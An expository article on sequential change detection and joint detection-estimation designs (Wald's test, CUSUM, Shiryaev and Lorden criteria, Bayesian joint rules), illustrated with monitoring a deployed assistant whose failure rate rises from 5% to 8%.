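# Detecting a change in a deployed AI system's behaviour and estimating its size: joint and separate sequential designs

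## Detecting a change and estimating its size: the basic ideas

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with a stream of observations whose distribution may change at an unknown time. The aim is to detect the change soon after it happens without raising too many false alarms. The field developed in industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, around Walter Shewhart's control charts. Its optimality theory followed between the 1950s and the 1970s, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. Engineers now apply the same methods to power networks, seismic sensors and the spread of epidemics.

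Parameter estimation is a neighbouring branch with its own theory. The statistician has data from a distribution with an unknown parameter and wants a value close to the true one. Anyone monitoring a deployed AI system needs both branches, because a company that learns its assistant has got worse will also want to know how much worse, to help it decide whether to withdraw the new version, repair it or leave it alone.

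### An assistant whose failure rate rises from 5% to 8%

Suppose an assistant handles a long stream of conversations and fails in 5% of them until, at some unknown time, an update raises the rate to 8%. A human rater or a judge model (a language model that scores another system's outputs) marks each conversation as a failure or a success, and the operator sees the marks one at a time. The operator wants an alarm when the rate rises and an estimate of the rise, whose true value is 3 percentage points.

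The distribution of the marks before the update is the baseline. The change point, written $\nu$, is the first conversation at the new failure rate, and the size of the change is the new rate minus the old one. Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic: the marks are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) on each side of the change point, and the operator knows the old rate of 5% exactly. Neither assumption holds in most real deployments.

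The operator's procedure consists of a stopping rule, a detector and an estimator. After each conversation, the stopping rule determines whether to stop and report or keep observing, using only the marks seen so far. $T$ is the conversation at which the operator stops. The detector then selects one of two hypotheses, "the rate is 5%" or "the rate has risen". The estimator uses the marks to estimate the size of the rise. One crude estimator is the share of failures in the last few hundred conversations minus 5%.

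A false alarm is a stop before the change point. The average run length is the mean number of conversations before a false alarm if the rate stays at 5% forever, and the detection delay is the number of conversations between the change point and the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but also shortens the average run length. The tutorial *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a stream of normally distributed values whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see by eye. With the threshold at 2, the procedure detects the change with a delay of 60 observations. With the threshold at 1, it would have reacted faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

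The usual measure of an estimator's accuracy is mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. If the operator knew that $n$ conversations came after the change, the share of failures among them would have a mean squared error of $0.08 \times 0.92 / n$. At 400 conversations, the square root of this is about 1.4 percentage points, which is large compared with the 3-point rise.

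The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the marks favour a failure rate of 8% over one of 5%. It is the probability of the marks if the rate is 8% divided by their probability if it is 5%. A single failure has a ratio of 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and a single success has a ratio of 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968. The ratios of independent conversations multiply, so a hundred conversations with eight failures, the average number at an 8% rate, favour 8% over 5% by only 2.2 to 1. An operator who also has prior probabilities can use the likelihood ratio to convert them into a posterior, the probability distribution of an unknown quantity given the data so far. The mean of the posterior is the estimate with the smallest mean squared error.

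### Wald's test of two fixed hypotheses

Suppose first that a new version has run at a constant rate since Monday, and the operator only wants to know whether that rate is 5% or 8%. Wald (1945) introduced the standard procedure for this case, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The operator updates the likelihood ratio after every conversation and compares it with two thresholds, $A$ above 1 and $B$ below 1. The test accepts 8% and stops if the ratio is at least $A$, accepts 5% and stops if it is at most $B$, and otherwise continues.

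Wald also supplied approximate thresholds. If $\alpha$ is the tolerated probability of accepting 8% when the truth is 5%, and $\beta$ the tolerated probability of the opposite mistake, then

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With both error probabilities at 5%, $A$ is 19 and $B$ is 1/19. Taking logarithms makes the test easier to follow because products become sums. Each failure then adds 0.470, each success subtracts 0.032, and the thresholds are ±2.94. On average, the sum rises by 0.0081 per conversation if the true rate is 8% and falls by 0.0070 if it is 5%. Wald's approximations imply that the test takes an average of about 330 conversations to reach a decision at 8% and about 380 at 5%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error probabilities needs about 720.

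That saving of roughly half is typical. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved, in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, that no test with error probabilities as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. Reinhard and Zoubir (2026) point out in their survey, *(Sequential) Joint Detection and Estimation*, that the approximate thresholds make the error probabilities smaller than the nominal ones, so the test runs longer than necessary.

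The theorem covers the number of observations and the two kinds of wrong decision, but not estimation. If the sum crosses the upper threshold at conversation 100, there must have been 13 failures, an observed rate of 13%. If it crosses at conversation 800, there must have been 57, a rate of 7.1%. The stopping time and the raw failure rate nearly determine each other, so an operator who reports the raw rate after an early stop will usually overstate the rise.

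### Page's CUSUM and a change part way through

Wald's sum works poorly when the rate changes part way, as it does in the original example. If the operator keeps only the upper threshold and lets the sum run, it stands near −70 after 10,000 normal conversations. Once the rate rises to 8%, the sum needs more than 8,000 further conversations just to climb back to zero, because the normal conversations before the change still count as evidence against it.

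The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the remedy in 1954. His cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, adds up the same log likelihood ratios but resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

where $z_n$ is 0.470 for a failure and −0.032 for a success. The alarm goes off when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Six conversations might go like this:

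| Conversation | Mark | $z_n$ | $W_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −0.032 | 0 |
| 2 | failure | +0.470 | 0.470 |
| 3 | success | −0.032 | 0.438 |
| 4 | success | −0.032 | 0.406 |
| 5 | failure | +0.470 | 0.876 |
| 6 | success | −0.032 | 0.844 |

It takes 15 successes in a row to cancel the effect of one failure on the sum. The sum drifts upwards when the failure rate is above about 6.4% and downwards when it is below.

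Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe how Lorden treated CUSUM as a family of one-sided Wald tests, with a new test starting at every conversation and an alarm as soon as any of them crosses the threshold. Lorden showed that if a single one-sided test has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever stopping when nothing has changed, the family has an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$. For a change at the start of the stream, the family's mean delay is no longer than the single test's. A threshold of $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.21, therefore guarantees at least 10,000 conversations between false alarms on average.

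For the assistant, this guarantee leads to a much higher threshold than necessary. A standard approximation treats the sum as a Brownian motion and corrects for the size of single steps. At that threshold, it gives an average run length of more than 1.5 million conversations and a mean delay of about 1,040. A threshold of about 4.2 is enough for an average run length of 10,000 and reduces the mean delay to about 410.

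Monitoring a stream for a change differs from Wald's test of two fixed hypotheses in more than the reset. Wald's test ends by accepting one of the hypotheses, and each decision has an error probability. A monitor never accepts "no change"; it keeps running until it raises an alarm. Its probability of a false alarm isn't useful either, because the sum will eventually cross any fixed threshold even if the rate stays at 5% forever. The average run length is therefore used instead of $\alpha$.

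The most important difference for estimation is that in Wald's setting every observation comes from the distribution whose parameter the operator wants, whereas here the record mixes observations from before and after the change. If an alarm sounds 410 conversations after a change, and 10,000 normal conversations came before the change, the average failure rate over the whole record is about 5.1%, which hides the rise almost completely. Estimating the new rate therefore requires a guess at when the change occurred. CUSUM provides one, because the most likely change point is the last time the sum was at zero, but the procedure has selected the conversations after that point for their many failures.

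The CUSUM above uses the 8% in every step, but an operator who already knew the new rate would have nothing to estimate. The 8% is better read as a design value, the increased rate the operator most wants to guard against. With this choice, the sum would still drift downwards if the rate rose only to 6%, and any alarm would be mostly due to chance. At 12%, the sum would climb more than three times as fast as at 8%.

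Xie and colleagues present two common ways to avoid fixing a single value for the new rate. The generalised likelihood ratio approach recomputes the sum with whichever new rate fits the recent data best, and the mixture approach averages over many candidate rates. Both bring estimation into the detector, but Reinhard and Zoubir remark that in existing change detection methods the estimate is an auxiliary step whose accuracy nobody controls.

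### Shiryaev's and Lorden's criteria

To call a detector optimal, we have to say how to average its delay. This is difficult because no rule with a given average run length has the smallest mean delay for every possible change point. Shiryaev and Lorden resolved the difficulty in quite different ways.

Shiryaev's formulation, from 1963, is Bayesian. Before each conversation there is a fixed probability $\rho$ that the change happens now, if it has not happened already, so that the change point has a geometric prior, $P(\nu = n) = \rho(1-\rho)^{n-1}$. A false alarm costs one unit and each conversation of delay costs $c$. The operator minimises

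$$P(T < \nu) + c\,E[(T-\nu)^+],$$

where the plus sign means that a negative delay counts as zero. An equivalent version minimises the mean delay under a limit on the probability of a false alarm.

The solution, as Karunamuni and Zhang summarise it in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, is to stop as soon as the posterior probability that the change has occurred exceeds a fixed level. To update that probability, $p$, the operator first allows for a change at the next conversation, which raises $p$ to $p + (1-p)\rho$, and then multiplies the odds that the change has occurred by the new mark's likelihood ratio. With $\rho$ at one in a thousand and $p$ at 0.50, a failure raises $p$ to 0.62 and a success lowers it to 0.49.

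All this requires a value for $\rho$, and few operators could say how often their assistant's behaviour shifts. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, did without a prior. His criterion takes every possible change point and every possible record of marks before it, works out the mean delay in each case, and keeps the largest:

$$\sup_{\nu}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; E_\nu[(T-\nu)^+ \mid X_1, \dots, X_{\nu-1}],$$

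where $X_1, \dots, X_{\nu-1}$ are the marks before the change. The best rule has the smallest worst case among all rules whose average run length is at least some chosen $\gamma$. For CUSUM the worst record is one that leaves the sum at zero just as the change arrives, so the 410 conversations above are already a worst-case figure.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal by this criterion in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986) later proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that it is exactly optimal for any average run length.

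Many statisticians find Lorden's criterion too pessimistic, since it assumes the least favourable history. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak uses a milder one that averages over histories and takes the worst case only over change points. Moustakides (2008) defends Lorden's criterion in *Sequential change detection revisited*. Shiryaev's and Pollak's criteria both assume that the time of the change does not depend on the observations so far, while Lorden's also covers changes that the observed history helps to trigger.

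For a deployed assistant, it seems safer to assume that the time of a change can depend on the data. For example, an operator might see a run of failures and rush out a repair that breaks something else. Moustakides also warns that placing the change at an arbitrary time in a simulation, unrelated to the data, favours methods that rely on this independence.

### Good parts and a poor whole

Neither Shiryaev's criterion nor Lorden's worst-case criterion includes estimation error. An operator who follows either will get a separate design, in which the detector sets the stopping time without regard to estimation and the estimator then uses the data collected by that time. In a joint design, the operator chooses the stopping rule, detector and estimator together, to minimise one overall objective or to meet all the error limits at once. *Joint Detection and Estimation* (Moustakides, Jajamovich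 and colleagues, 2011) argues for the joint approach on the grounds that the best detector followed by the best estimator need not be the best combination.

The assistant example shows why one might expect this. A good CUSUM stops about 410 conversations after the change. Even if the change point is known exactly, an estimate of a 3-point rise from that many conversations has a typical error of 1.3 percentage points, and reducing the error to half a point takes about 2,900 conversations. However, the operator can sound the alarm at 410 and keep counting, unless the alarm leads to the withdrawal of the faulty version, which ends the data collection. It is far from clear in advance how much a joint design gains over this obvious alternative.

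Most of the theory concerns two fixed hypotheses, as in Wald's test, so it does not directly settle the matter. Moustakides, Jajamovich and colleagues apply it to change points retrospectively, after all the data have been collected. Reinhard and Zoubir still list the sequential version as an open problem, which requires a stopping rule that controls both false alarms and the quality of the estimate after a change.

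A separate design need not "lose information". Xie and colleagues use the phrase for Shewhart's chart, which judges each observation by itself and ignores the past. Applied to single conversations, such a chart could only sound at the first failure, which comes after 20 conversations on average when the system is behaving normally, or never. CUSUM followed by an estimator with access to the full record does not ignore the past in this way, but it may stop before the operator has collected enough data for a good estimate, or have a higher total cost than a joint design. Information is lost if the operator passes on the alarm but discards the marks.

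## Theorems and simulations for two fixed hypotheses

The theory of joint designs comes from radar and communications. A radar operator has to decide whether an aircraft is present and, if it is, estimate its position. Middleton and Esposito published the first systematic treatment in 1968. *Sequential Joint Detection and Estimation: Optimum Tests and Applications* (Yılmaz, Li and Wang, 2014) credits them with a Bayesian framework that gives the best detector and estimator for different degrees of coupling between the two tasks. Fredriksen, Middleton and Vandelinde extended the framework to several hypotheses in 1972. Interest then declined until after 2000, according to *Bayesian Sequential Joint Detection and Estimation under Multiple Hypotheses* (Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir, 2020).

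A Bayesian design of this kind gives each type of error a weight and minimises the expected total. The weights are hard to choose because, as Reinhard and Zoubir point out, the probability of a wrong decision falls exponentially with the number of observations, while the squared error of an estimate falls only in inverse proportion to it. Weights that balance the two at one sample size will therefore not balance them at another. Moustakides and colleagues instead capped the two detection errors and minimised the estimation error under those caps. Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir later capped every error and minimised the expected number of observations. All these formulations lead to much the same detector, and the derivation takes a few lines.

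### The joint rule, step by step

Suppose the operator has stopped observing and holds data $x$. The two hypotheses, $H_0$ and $H_1$, have known prior probabilities. Each may have an unknown parameter, $\theta_0$ or $\theta_1$, with a known prior distribution. For a new version of the assistant that has run since Monday with a constant failure rate, $H_0$ could be "the failure rate is 5%", which leaves nothing to estimate. $H_1$ would then be "the failure rate is higher than 5%", with the size of the rise as $\theta_1$.

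The operator sets four weights. A false alarm, which means accepting $H_1$ when $H_0$ is true, adds $\lambda_0$ to the loss, and a miss adds $\lambda_1$. If the operator accepts the right hypothesis, the squared error of the estimate, multiplied by $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$, is added instead. After a wrong decision the estimation error counts as zero, because an estimate of $\theta_1$ has no true value to compare with if $H_0$ holds.

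The estimator comes first. If the operator accepts $H_1$ and reports the value $a$, the expected squared error given the data is

$$E[(a-\theta_1)^2 \mid H_1, x] = V_1 + (a - m_1)^2,$$

where $m_1$ and $V_1$ are the mean and variance of the posterior for $\theta_1$. Reporting the posterior mean removes the second term and leaves the posterior variance. Moustakides and colleagues proved that the posterior mean is still the best estimator when the operator issues estimates only after accepting $H_1$, whatever the detector.

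The expected cost of accepting each hypothesis follows directly:

$$D_1 = \lambda_0 P(H_0 \mid x) + \mu_1 P(H_1 \mid x)\,V_1,$$
$$D_0 = \lambda_1 P(H_1 \mid x) + \mu_0 P(H_0 \mid x)\,V_0.$$

In both lines, the first term is the weighted probability that the accepted hypothesis is wrong, and the second is the weighted posterior variance of its parameter. The best detector picks the cheaper hypothesis. After collecting terms, it accepts $H_1$ when

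$$P(H_1 \mid x)\,(\lambda_1 - \mu_1 V_1) \;\ge\; P(H_0 \mid x)\,(\lambda_0 - \mu_0 V_0).$$

If $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are zero, this is an ordinary likelihood ratio test in which the operator accepts $H_1$ when the posterior odds reach $\lambda_0/\lambda_1$. Otherwise the threshold depends on how precisely the data determine the parameters.

Suppose a false alarm and a miss each carry a loss of 10, and each squared percentage point of estimation error adds a loss of 2. The data give a 70% probability that the assistant's failure rate has risen. If the posterior standard deviation of the rise is 1.4 points, accepting $H_1$ has an expected loss of 5.7, with 3.0 from the possible false alarm and 2.7 from imprecision. Accepting $H_0$ has an expected loss of 7, so the operator reports a rise. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the expected loss of accepting $H_1$ is 8.6, so the operator reports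 no change, although a rise is still 70% probable.

When the data are normally distributed with known variance and the priors are normal, the joint detector reduces to a likelihood ratio test whose threshold accounts for estimation error. The posterior variances then depend on the number of observations but not on their values, so the threshold is the same for every record of a given length.

### Precision gained by turning cases away

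Moustakides and colleagues assume that only $H_1$ has a parameter and that the sample size is fixed. Their starting point is the Neyman–Pearson test, the likelihood ratio test that has the fewest misses for a given false alarm probability. They allow more misses than this minimum and use the slack to improve the estimates. Their theorem says that the best detector accepts $H_1$ when

$$L\,(k_1 - C) \ge k_2.$$

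Here $L$ is the likelihood ratio, averaged over the prior for the parameter, and $C$ is the expected loss of the best estimate given the data. For squared error, $C$ is the posterior variance, and the inequality has the same form as the one derived above with nothing to estimate under $H_0$. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ make both detection errors equal to their caps. If the cap on false alarms is loose enough, the decision no longer depends on $L$, and the detector accepts $H_1$ whenever the estimate is precise.

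Reinhard and Zoubir's survey illustrates this with a small example of ten normal observations with variance 9. Their mean is zero under $H_0$ and equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 6 under $H_1$. At a false alarm probability of 5%, the Neyman–Pearson test accepts $H_1$ when the sample mean exceeds about 1.57, and it misses 14.7% of signals. As the permitted miss probability rises, the mean squared error falls linearly, because the joint detector also accepts $H_0$ when the sample mean is in a band around 3.5.

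A sample mean of 3.5 favours a signal by more than 400 to 1. The detector still decides there is no signal in such cases, because the posterior is widest in the middle of the prior's range and a miss there removes a large estimation error from the total. Part of the improvement therefore comes from counting the estimation error after a miss as zero. Moustakides and colleagues avoid this particular effect by averaging only over the cases in which the operator issues an estimate.

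A monitor should not suppress a well-supported alarm just because the size of the change is uncertain. Moustakides and colleagues make a similar point about radar, where it helps to know that a target exists even if its position is unclear. In their second design, the Neyman–Pearson test alone determines whether the alarm is raised. A further test then labels the estimate as reliable if its posterior cost is below a threshold, but the alarm goes out whether or not the estimate passes.

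They simulated this second design on a radar with several antennas, at a false alarm probability of one in a thousand and with 200,000 runs for each signal strength. With two transmitting and two receiving antennas, and a signal as strong as the noise, withholding half the estimates reduced the mean squared error of the rest by a factor of ten. With three of each, withholding a quarter was enough for the same reduction. When the signal had a hundredth the power of the noise, they had to withhold more than half the estimates to halve the error.

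These gains come entirely from selection. The estimator is always the posterior mean, and average accuracy improves because the worst estimates are left out. An operator with a separate design could do the same by publishing the posterior variance next to each estimate and ignoring estimates with a large variance.

For the retrospective change-point problem in the same paper, let $L_\nu$ be the likelihood ratio for a change at observation $\nu$, which compares the two distributions from $\nu$ to the end of the record, and let $\pi_\nu$ be the prior probability of a change there. Naming the wrong change point costs one unit, however near the miss. The best estimate is then the $\nu$ with the largest $\pi_\nu L_\nu$, and the joint detector reports a change when

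$$(k_1 - 1)\sum_\nu \pi_\nu L_\nu + \max_\nu \pi_\nu L_\nu \ge k_2.$$

For the same total evidence, this detector is more willing to report a change if the evidence points to one particular time.

Moustakides and colleagues give no numerical results for this application; all the simulations in their 2011 paper concern radar. The formulas also cover only the time of the change, not its size. The all-or-nothing loss would suit an abrupt, large change better than the change in the assistant. The assistant's log likelihood ratio grows so slowly after the change that change points a hundred conversations apart are almost equally plausible, so hardly any estimate would be exactly right.

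### A larger estimate needs less evidence

The first full sequential solution came from Yılmaz, Moustakides and Wang (2013), in *Sequential Joint Detection and Estimation*. Their observations follow the model

$$y_t = x\,h_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is normal noise and $x$ is the unknown quantity, zero under $H_0$ and normally distributed under $H_1$. The receiver also observes $h_t$, the strength of the communication channel at time $t$. When $h_t$ is close to zero, $y_t$ carries almost no information about $x$.

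These authors treat a miss differently. Accepting $H_0$ amounts to estimating $x$ as zero, so they charge the squared error of that estimate, $x^2$, on top of a fixed cost $c_1$. A false alarm costs $c_0$, and $c_e$ is the weight on squared error. Let $\hat{x}$ be the posterior mean of $x$ and $V$ its posterior variance. Relative to the probability of the data under $H_0$, accepting $H_1$ costs $c_0 + L c_e V$. Accepting $H_0$ costs $L(c_1 + c_e(\hat{x}^2 + V))$, because the expected value of $x^2$ is the squared mean plus the variance. The variance appears on both sides and cancels, so the detector accepts $H_1$ when

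$$c_0 \le L\,(c_1 + c_e\,\hat{x}^2).$$

With all three costs equal to one, an estimate near zero requires a likelihood ratio of at least 1. An estimate of 1 requires only 1/2, and an estimate of 3 only 1/10, because missing a large effect carries a larger penalty than missing a small one. This is much closer to what the operator of an assistant would want than the band around 3.5 in the previous example. Both detectors are optimal joint designs, but they behave so differently because their cost functions penalise a miss differently.

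In the normal model used by Yılmaz, Moustakides and Wang, $L$ increases with $\hat{x}^2$ for a given history of channel strengths. A likelihood ratio test with a lower threshold would therefore make exactly the same decisions as their joint detector, although they stress that the detector is no longer a likelihood ratio test, because the estimate enters the decision. For example, with noise and prior variances of 1, a prior centred on zero, a total channel energy $\sum h_t^2$ of 9, $c_0 = c_1 = 1$ and $c_e = 10$, the joint detector accepts $H_1$ when $|\hat{x}| \ge 0.31$, which is equivalent to $L \ge 0.51$. A test designed for detection alone would require $L \ge 1$, or $|\hat{x}| \ge 0.48$. The separate design does worse here only because its threshold leaves out the estimation cost, and the operator could correct that without changing the form of the test.

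Their stopping rule is unusual in that it ignores $y_t$. They allow the stopping time to depend only on the channel strengths, because the general problem is intractable. If the rule could also use $y_t$, even pure detection would require thresholds that vary with the sequence of channel strengths, and nobody can calculate these analytically. The restriction works well for estimation in this model. The posterior variance of $x$ is

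$$V_t = \frac{\sigma^2}{U_t + \sigma^2/\sigma_x^2}, \qquad U_t = \sum_{n=1}^{t} h_n^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\sigma_x^2$ the prior variance. It depends on the channel strengths alone. Yılmaz, Moustakides and Wang prove that the best achievable total cost also depends only on $U_t$ and falls steadily as $U_t$ grows. The earliest time at which the cost meets its limit is therefore the first time that $U_t$ reaches a fixed threshold.

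The result holds for any distribution of the channel strengths, even if they depend on one another, provided that $U_t$ grows without bound. But the operator gives up the main benefit of Wald's test, which stops early when the data happen to be clear. If $h_t$ is constant, as it would be for a monitor with no side process to observe, $U_t$ grows by the same amount at every step and the stopping time is fixed in advance. Reinhard and Zoubir raise a related objection, that keeping the cost below its limit for every set of observations takes more observations on average than the classical formulation does.

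Yılmaz, Li and Wang extended the theory to parameters under both hypotheses and to a much wider class of models. They also penalise estimation errors after a wrong decision, so the best estimate becomes a weighted average of the posterior means under $H_0$ and $H_1$. The weight on $H_1$ grows with the likelihood ratio. If all estimation errors are weighted equally, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the two posterior means are 0 and 3 percentage points, the best estimate is a rise of 2.25 points. The operator still has to set the error weights by hand. Reinhard and colleagues see this as the framework's main drawback, because it is difficult to find weights that give a particular error probability or precision.

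### Limits on every error

Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir (2018), in *Bayesian Sequential Joint Detection and Estimation*, let the operator state the required performance directly. Write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ for the mean squared errors under the two hypotheses, again counting zero after a wrong decision. Bars denote limits. The problem is to find the stopping rule, detector and estimators that solve

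$$\min E[T] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \le \bar\alpha,\;\; \beta \le \bar\beta,\;\; e_0 \le \bar e_0,\;\; e_1 \le \bar e_1.$$

With a fixed sample size, the estimates could be improved only by missing more changes. Here the operator can collect more data instead, and so can control all four errors at once.

The theory assumes that the observations are i.i.d. given the parameter, and that neither the hypothesis nor the parameter changes while the operator is observing. It also requires a summary of fixed size, $s_n$, that contains all the relevant information in the first $n$ observations. For the assistant, the number of conversations and the number of failures would be enough. The operator must stop by some maximum number of observations, $N$.

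For given weights, the best estimators and detector at the moment of stopping are the ones derived above, so the cost of stopping is $g = \min(D_0, D_1)$. Each further observation costs one unit. Let $J_n(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from observation $n$ onwards when the summary is $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$J_n(s) = \min\{\,g(s),\; 1 + E[J_{n+1}(s_{n+1}) \mid s_n = s]\,\}, \qquad J_N(s) = g(s).$$

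The solution works backwards from observation $N$, where the operator has to stop and incurs the cost $g$. At observation $N-1$, the operator compares the cost of stopping now with one unit plus the average cost after the next observation, using the current posterior to calculate the probability of each value that observation could take. If stopping now costs 8, and the next observation would make it 5 or 8 with equal probability, continuing costs 1 + 6.5 = 7.5, so the operator continues. Repeating the comparison for every possible summary at every earlier step gives the complete stopping rule.

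The remaining problem is to find weights that produce the required errors. For fixed weights, the expected cost from the start under the best rule is

$$J_0 = E[T] + P(H_0)(\lambda_0\alpha + \mu_0 e_0) + P(H_1)(\lambda_1\beta + \mu_1 e_1).$$

Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir proved that the derivative of $J_0$ with respect to each weight is the error that the weight multiplies, times the prior probability of the corresponding hypothesis. For example, the derivative with respect to $\lambda_0$ is $P(H_0)\alpha$. The weights therefore act as Lagrange multipliers. The operator takes the weighted sum of errors in $J_0$, replaces each error with its limit, subtracts the result from $J_0$, and maximises the difference over the weights. A weight should rise while its error is above the limit and fall while it is below. At the maximum, each error either equals its limit or has a weight of zero, and the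 maximum value is the smallest expected number of observations possible under those limits.

In the first numerical example, the operator has to decide whether the mean of normal data is negative ($H_0$) or positive ($H_1$), and then estimate it. Each observation has a weight of one. In the solution, a miss has a weight of 235, so it counts as much as 235 observations, and a squared error of one unit under $H_1$ has a weight of 74. Raising the limit on the squared error under $H_1$ from 0.2 to 0.9 reduced the weight on that error to zero, because the data needed for detection already made the estimate precise enough.

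Their second example, in which the variance of the data is unknown, has a stranger solution. Under $H_0$ the variance is at most 1, and under $H_1$ it is above 1.3. When the sample variance exceeds 12, the optimal rule stops and accepts $H_0$, despite overwhelming evidence for $H_1$. They explain that a large variance is hard to estimate, so the rule loses less by deliberately making the wrong decision than by waiting for a precise estimate. The effect disappears when they double the permitted squared error under $H_1$ from 0.25 to 0.5. An operator who adopts this formulation should check for regions where the rule decides against the evidence before using it.

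### A stopping rule without the Bellman equation

Solving the Bellman equation requires a grid over all possible summaries. In the 2018 example with an unknown mean, the authors used 1,600 grid points for the summary and 6,000 for the next observation, although the summary at each step is a single number. The work grows rapidly with every additional dimension. Reinhard, Fauß and Zoubir (2021), in *Asymptotically Optimal Procedures for Sequential Joint Detection and Estimation*, replaced the equation with a much simpler rule, which stops as soon as

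$$\frac{g}{n+1} \le 1.$$

The operator only has to calculate the current cost of stopping. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the right hypothesis is already certain and the posterior variance is proportional to $1/n$, so that $g = K/n$ for some constant $K$. One more observation reduces the cost of stopping by

$$\frac{K}{n} - \frac{K}{n+1} = \frac{K}{n(n+1)} = \frac{g}{n+1}.$$

So the rule stops when the next observation would save no more than it costs. If $K$ is 900, the saving is 1.03 after 29 observations and 0.97 after 30, so the operator stops at 30.

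In general the hypothesis isn't certain, but the authors proved that the rule becomes optimal as all the error limits tend to zero. Strict limits require long records, and as a record grows, the probability of the wrong hypothesis falls exponentially and becomes negligible. The posterior variance falls only as $1/n$, so it makes up nearly the whole cost. They report that with ordinary limits the rule needs only slightly more observations on average than the exact solution.

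The proof requires each hypothesis to have a parameter to estimate. If $H_0$ has none, the cost of accepting it is just the weighted probability of a miss, which falls exponentially, and $g/(n+1)$ no longer measures the value of another observation. Suppose the cost of stopping is 20 after 30 observations and falls by a tenth with each new one. The next observation would reduce that cost by 2 and add a sampling cost of 1, but the rule would already have stopped. A monitor with an exactly known baseline of 5% has no parameter to estimate under $H_0$. The condition holds if the operator also wants an estimate of the baseline rate.

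### The simulations and a fairer comparison

Each paper in the series compares the joint design with one in which a sequential detector sets the stopping time and the posterior mean is then used as the estimate. In the two papers on two hypotheses, the detector is Wald's test, with the likelihoods averaged over the priors. The results in the 2018 paper come from ten million simulated runs per design.

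| Simulation | Design | Mean observations | Squared error under $H_0$ (limit) | Squared error under $H_1$ (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mean | joint | 13.87 | 0.367 (0.350) | 0.204 (0.200) |
| Unknown mean | separate | 13.67 | 0.721 (0.350) | 0.801 (0.200) |
| Unknown mean, relaxed limit | joint | 10.04 | 0.367 (0.350) | 0.755 (0.900) |
| Unknown mean, relaxed limit | separate | 13.67 | 0.720 (0.350) | 0.801 (0.900) |
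| Unknown variance | joint | 16.00 | 0.026 (0.025) | 0.262 (0.250) |
| Unknown variance | separate | 15.95 | 0.033 (0.025) | 0.343 (0.250) |

Reinhard and colleagues attribute the joint design's small excesses over the limits to numerical inaccuracy and simulation error. Both designs kept the error probabilities within their limits. In the first and third comparisons, they also used almost the same number of observations, so their precision is easy to compare. With an unknown mean, the joint design had about half the separate design's squared error under $H_0$ and about a quarter of it under $H_1$. With an unknown variance, the separate design's errors were only about 30% larger than the joint design's.

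The first of these gaps is largely due to a weak detector. Wald's test reached the maximum of 100 observations in 3.4% of runs, mostly because some means were so close to zero that their sign was hard to determine. Those runs account for a quarter of its average length. The joint design reached the maximum in only 0.004% of runs. Wald and Wolfowitz's optimality theorem covers two fully known distributions, so it does not apply here, where all the observations in a run share an unknown mean.

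The relaxed case confirms this. The joint design met the same limits on false alarms and misses as Wald's test with 10.04 observations instead of 13.67, even though it also had to meet limits on estimation. The best pure detector would therefore need at most about 10 observations to meet the limits on false alarms and misses. An operator could get at least part of the joint design's advantage by replacing the detector and keeping the estimator separate.

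In 2026, Reinhard and Zoubir simulated the earlier example, in which the mean is either zero or between 1 and 6, this time with sequential observations. The two hypotheses were equally likely. They limited the error probabilities to 5% and the mean squared error to 0.2, and added a joint design with a fixed sample size large enough to meet all the limits.

| | Limit | Joint | Separate | Fixed sample |
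|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm probability | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| Miss probability | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Mean squared error under $H_1$ | 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.930 | 0.197 |
| Mean observations | – | 22.10 | 12.15 | 36 |
| Mean observations under $H_0$ | – | 11.40 | 14.41 | 36 |
| Mean observations under $H_1$ | – | 32.78 | 9.88 | 36 |

The separate design stopped early and missed the precision limit by a factor of more than four. When there was a signal, Wald's test reached a decision after about 10 observations on average, while the joint design continued to about 33 because the mean was still uncertain. When there was no signal, the joint design stopped sooner than Wald's test. Most of the joint design's reduction in observations relative to the fixed sample also came from cases with no signal, since it needed only 9% fewer when a signal was present.

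The separate design used little more than half as many observations as the joint design, so this table does not show that separate designs are four or five times less accurate for the same number of observations. The table also does not show how many observations would be needed to keep the separate detector and continue until the estimate is precise enough. The 2018 paper mentions a benchmark of this sort, with Wald's test and an estimator for each hypothesis running in parallel. The authors did not run it, arguing that combining three stopping rules would be complicated and the result still not optimal. In the 2021 and 2026 papers, the detector again sets the separate design's stopping time, regardless of how precise the estimate is.

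A rough calculation can stand in for the missing comparison. Suppose the operator runs Wald's test and stops if it accepts $H_0$. If it accepts $H_1$, the operator continues to a total of 37 observations before reporting the posterior mean. With a variance of 9, the mean of 37 observations has a squared error of 9/37, or 0.243. Knowing that the true mean lies between 1 and 6 reduces this to just under 0.2, so the design meets the precision limit. The detection errors remain at 2.8% and 3.9%, because the extra observations do not affect the decision.

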